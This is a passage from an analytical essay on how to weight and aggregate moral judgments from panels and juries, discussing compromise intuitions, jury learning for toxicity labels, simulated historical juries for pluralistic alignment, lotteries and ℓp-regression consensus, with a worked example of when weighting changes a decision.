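*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) had US participants choose between the results of precise rules by asking which of three health proposals was the "best compromise" for three groups of equal size. In one scenario, a proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. Adding up the benefits favours the unequal proposal, by 203 to 153, but multiplying them (the Nash product) favours the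 equal one, by 132,651 to 10,201.

When the two rules disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the higher product. Without a chart, they chose it in 116 of 216 responses and the one with the higher sum in 37. With charts, they chose the higher-product proposal in 145 to 165 of 216 responses, depending on the chart.

This is useful evidence about how people want to share benefits, but the participants weren't deciding which moral view was true. The rule also doesn't remove the problem of weights. When groups differ in size or power, the Nash product raises each group's benefit $u_a$ to the power of a weight $b_a$ before multiplying:

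$$\prod_a u_a^{\,b_a}$$

People could all accept this formula and still disagree about whether $b_a$ should reflect a group's population, its number of volunteers or something else.

### Jury learning

An early experiment on changing a panel's composition dealt with toxic online comments. Developers usually train a program to detect them by asking several people to label each comment and keeping the majority's answer. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) wanted developers to choose explicitly whose labels should count.

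Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, the raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. They trained a model to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. A user of the system then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example by reserving six seats for women. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and reports the median jury's result. The jurors' ratings are therefore predictions of what real people would say, and nobody deliberates or votes on the new comment.

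Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to each fill a 12-seat jury for an imaginary social media platform, choosing jurors by gender, race and political affiliation. The 16 juries they could analyse had, on average, 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors found among the original raters and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. The juries' classifications differed from those of a standard classifier on 14% of comments.

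Composition may not account for all of the 14% of results that changed, because the comparison also replaced the standard model, which makes one prediction per comment, with a more accurate one that predicts each person's rating. On a scale from 0 to 4, the new model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for the standard model. Running the new model with the original mix of raters would have separated the two effects. Toxicity is also only partly a moral question.

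The system has two features that would help the organiser of a moral panel. The first is that it shows how much results vary between juries with the same composition. In the running example, if she could repeatedly draw 70 judges from A, 20 from B and 10 from C, V would win on about 62% of panels, lose on 30% and tie on the rest. Two organisers who agree on the composition could therefore reach different decisions.

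The other is the "counterfactual jury", the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict. On the volunteer panel, at least 16 of A's seats would have to go to other groups, nearly all of them to C, before W would be the expected winner. On a panel that matches the population, moving six seats would be enough. If a result depends on six seats, the organiser should check those seats carefully before acting on the result.

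### Juries from three centuries

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes letting a jury of models, each representing one person's values, choose among an AI system's possible answers, and updating the jury as society's values change. Freedman tested this with different juries and voting rules, using only simulated jurors rather than votes from historical or living people.

Each simulated juror has a weight for six moral concerns, taken from a questionnaire that psychologists use to compare moral outlooks. Freedman set the average weights by hand for two outlooks in each of three centuries, then drew individual jurors at random around those averages:

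| Century and outlook | Share | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th, traditionalist | 75% | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 16th, reformist | 25% | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 20th, traditionalist | 50% | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 20th, liberal | 50% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 21st, progressive | 70% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
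| 21st, conservative | 30% | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Every possible answer has a rating from −2 to 2 on each concern. A juror multiplies these ratings by her weights, adds the results and ranks the answers by their totals. For example, one answer, that blasphemy is a poison the magistrate must cut out, is rated −1 for care, 1 for proportionality, 1 for authority and 2 for purity. A typical 16th-century traditionalist gives it a total of 3.9, and a typical 21st-century progressive gives it −2.6.

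The system estimated the jurors' weights from their choices between pairs of answers, without seeing the true weights. The estimates put 86% to 91% of new pairs in the right order. Freedman then formed four kinds of jury with 30 members each, one for each century and one drawn equally from all three. The juries chose among ten answers to each of three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the answers.

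Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times and counted the votes in four ways:

- plurality, which picks the answer with the most first places;
- instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the weakest answer and transfers its votes;
- Borda, which gives points for every position in the ranking;
- Copeland, which picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests.

The table gives the number of the answer that won most often. Where there are two, the winner depended on the voting rule.

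| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 or 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 or 1 | 4 or 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4 | 3 |

Changing the jury's composition changed the winner more often than changing the voting rule did. Pairs of the four juries, compared on the same question and under the same rule, produced different winners in 52 of 72 comparisons, while pairs of the four rules, applied to the same question and jury, did so in 15 of 72. All four rules produced the same winner in seven of the nine cases with a single-century jury, but in only one of the three with a mixed jury.

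These numbers are weak evidence of how much composition would matter on a real panel. Freedman wrote the profiles so that they would disagree and picked questions likely to divide the centuries. Replacing a 16th-century jury with a 21st-century one is also a far bigger change than moving a few seats between groups A and C. Freedman acknowledges that the experiment is too small to support general conclusions about when the voting rule matters.

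Freedman suggests that the rule may matter more when jurors come from diverse groups, but the evidence for this is thin. The 20th-century jurors agreed with each other almost as little as the mixed jurors did. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.08 or 0.09, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the mixed jurors. Yet all four rules gave the 20th-century jury the same winner on every question.

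A better explanation may be that the mixed jury's 16th-century members were unusually united. On gender equality and marriage, the 16th century's favourite answer won in the mixed jury under plurality and instant runoff, while the 20th century's won under Borda and Copeland. The 16th-century jurors held only a third of the seats, but their rankings were much more alike than those of jurors from the other centuries, so they could concentrate their first-place votes on one answer while everyone else's were spread out. An organiser who gives a united minority more seats should expect the voting rule to affect how much influence those seats carry.

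Freedman also treats the age of the votes as part of the composition. Keeping old jurors makes a jury larger but less up to date. If values shift by at most $\delta$ between rounds of recruitment, and the jury weights the last $\omega$ rounds equally, this adds at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$ to the distance between the jury and the current population. For example, if support for V falls by two percentage points a year, an organiser who combines five yearly panels will overstate it by four points, which is twice the gap between the population-weighted share of 0.52 and the break-even point.

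Changing only the aggregation rule can also have a large effect. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026) reports a system that treats people's comments on moral conflicts as weighted testimony and looks for the verdict that best satisfies a set of logical constraints. Across 600 high-conflict cases, it overturned 62% of the popularity-based verdicts and agreed with independent human evaluators 86% of the time. But the cases were chosen for their conflict, so the 62% isn't typical of moral questions, and someone also had to choose the evaluators.

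### Choosing before the votes are in

Anyone who picks a weighting after seeing the four results is also picking the decision. The organiser can avoid this by publishing her groups, weights and pooling rule before she opens the ballots. She should also say in advance how she will treat judges who misunderstand the question, or she could treat them in whatever way gives the result she wants.

A rule fixed before anyone sees the votes can still vary a jury's composition with the question. Gordon and colleagues imagine a social network whose owner and members agree to reserve four of a jury's twelve seats for the group that a news story concerns, such as women when the story is about women's rights.

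Committing in advance prevents one kind of cheating, but it doesn't make the chosen weights right. Freedman warns that choosing the jury, the questions and the voting rule involves value judgements, and that an unrepresentative result could look democratically legitimate. Publishing the rule at least lets people object to it before they know whether it helps them.

### Reporting a range or an average

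The organiser could instead report all four results, with credences from 0.40 to 0.56 and policy values from −2 to +1.2. This would show the decision-maker that the choice of standard could reverse the decision. Recruiting more judges in the same way would reduce random error but wouldn't narrow this range, because the range comes from disagreement about what the weights are for.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) supports this kind of openness. It recommends that reviewers with different philosophical outlooks disclose how far they agree and why they differ, and it warns against averaging unresolved disagreements. It also argues that neither surveys nor weighted votes can justify restricting a minority's fundamental rights. If that is right, some policies should not be put to the panel at all, however the organiser would weight the votes.

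A committee that has to act must still turn the range into a decision. One possible rule is to adopt the policy only if every weighting favours it, but this gives an advantage to doing nothing, which may be more harmful.

Averaging the four results gives a credence of 0.49, which makes the policy worth −0.2. Averaging is reasonable if the decision-maker thinks each standard is equally likely to supply the right credence, but the result depends on which standards she includes. If she leaves out equal group weighting, the average is 0.52 and the policy passes. If she instead adds the 0.34 from matching the panel to the world's population, the average is 0.46.

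The four numbers also measure different things. The 0.48 is a weighted vote share, but the same assumptions about accuracy gave a probability of 0.25 that V is true. A decision-maker who averages credences in V should use the 0.25, which lowers the average to 0.43 and the policy's value to about −1.3. If she regards equal group weighting as a fair way to share power, she should also leave its 0.40 out of the average, because it isn't an estimate of V's probability.

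Another compromise is a lottery, which Newberry and Ord (2021) suggest in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* for a moral parliament like that of Kuilman and colleagues. After negotiating, the delegates vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the delegates in the running example simply voted for their own theory's choice, the policy would have a 56% chance of adoption under one vote per judge and a 40% chance under equal group weighting. A small change in composition would then cause only a small change in the policy's chance of adoption, and a minority would sometimes win. However, even an option with little support could win, and a hospital might find it hard to tell a patient that it had chosen its policy by lottery.

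### Protecting the worst-served group

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, offer a way to decide how much protection to give the people who are furthest from the result. Their method, ℓp-regression, produces the kind of compromise that Abia Alonso and colleagues discuss for participatory budgets. With a weight for each group, the compromise $s$ minimises

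$$\left(\sum_g w_g\,|c_g - s|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

In the running example, $c_g$ is the support for V in group $g$, and $w_g$ is the group's share of the influence. When $p$ is 1, the result is the weighted median, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call the utilitarian solution. When $p$ is 2, the result is the weighted average. When $p$ is infinite, the result is the value that makes the largest disagreement as small as possible.

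| Weighting | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=3$ | Infinite $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per judge | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Population | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Equal group | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With population weights and $p=2$, the compromise is 0.32 away from group C's support for V but only 0.08 away from group A's. With an infinite $p$, both distances are 0.20. Under population weights, the policy passes only if $p$ is below about 2.5.

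In the last column, the organiser doesn't have to choose weights, because only the two most extreme groups affect the compromise. But this gives a great deal of power to whoever is most extreme. If one volunteer from a fourth group gave V no support, the compromise would fall from 0.40 to 0.30.

Lera-Leri and colleagues found the same pattern in survey data from 34 European countries. They measured the preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of each country's citizens who said religion was important in their lives. With $p=1$, the consensus was 0.504 when every country counted equally and 0.444 when countries were weighted by population, so weighting by population changed which value came first. With an infinite $p$, the consensus was 0.58 either way, halfway between Georgia, at 0.94, and Czechia, at 0.22, so the exact views of the other 32 countries made no difference.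 They intended this to illustrate the method, not to give a realistic account of European values.

To help decision-makers choose $p$, Lera-Leri and colleagues calculate the point at which the result is equally far from the two extremes. This describes what a given $p$ does, but it isn't a reason to prefer one. They also suggest letting each member of society choose a $p$, but those choices would then have to be combined too. A moderate $p$ seems best for an organiser who wants to protect small groups without giving one extreme group half the say, though she can't use the method to determine the exact value.

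### When the weighting makes no difference

Before arguing about weights, the organiser should check whether they could change the decision. Suppose the policy is worth +20 if V is right and −10 if W is right. The policy is then worth $30c - 10$, so it is better than doing nothing whenever $c$ is above 1/3. All four vote shares pass that test:

| Weighting | Credence in V | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
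| One vote per judge | 0.56 | +6.8 |
| Population | 0.52 | +5.6 |
| Accuracy | 0.48 | +4.4 |
| Equal group | 0.40 | +2 |

Any weighting that gives group A more than a third of the influence favours this policy, however it divides the rest between B and C. People who disagree about fairness and expertise can therefore agree on what to do.

More generally, if the policy gains $v$ when V is right and loses $w$ when W is right, the break-even credence in V is $w/(v+w)$. The four weightings lead to different decisions only if this falls between 0.40 and 0.56, that is, when $w$ is between about 0.67 and 1.27 times $v$. Outside that range, the organiser can use the simplest weighting because all four lead to the same decision.

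She should also vary the other assumptions in the calculation. If she trusts the assumed accuracies enough to use the probability of 0.25, the policy is worth −2.5 and she should still reject it. The stakes may also be uncertain. If she rescales the two views' values by their standard deviations, the break-even credence returns to 0.5 and the weighting matters again.
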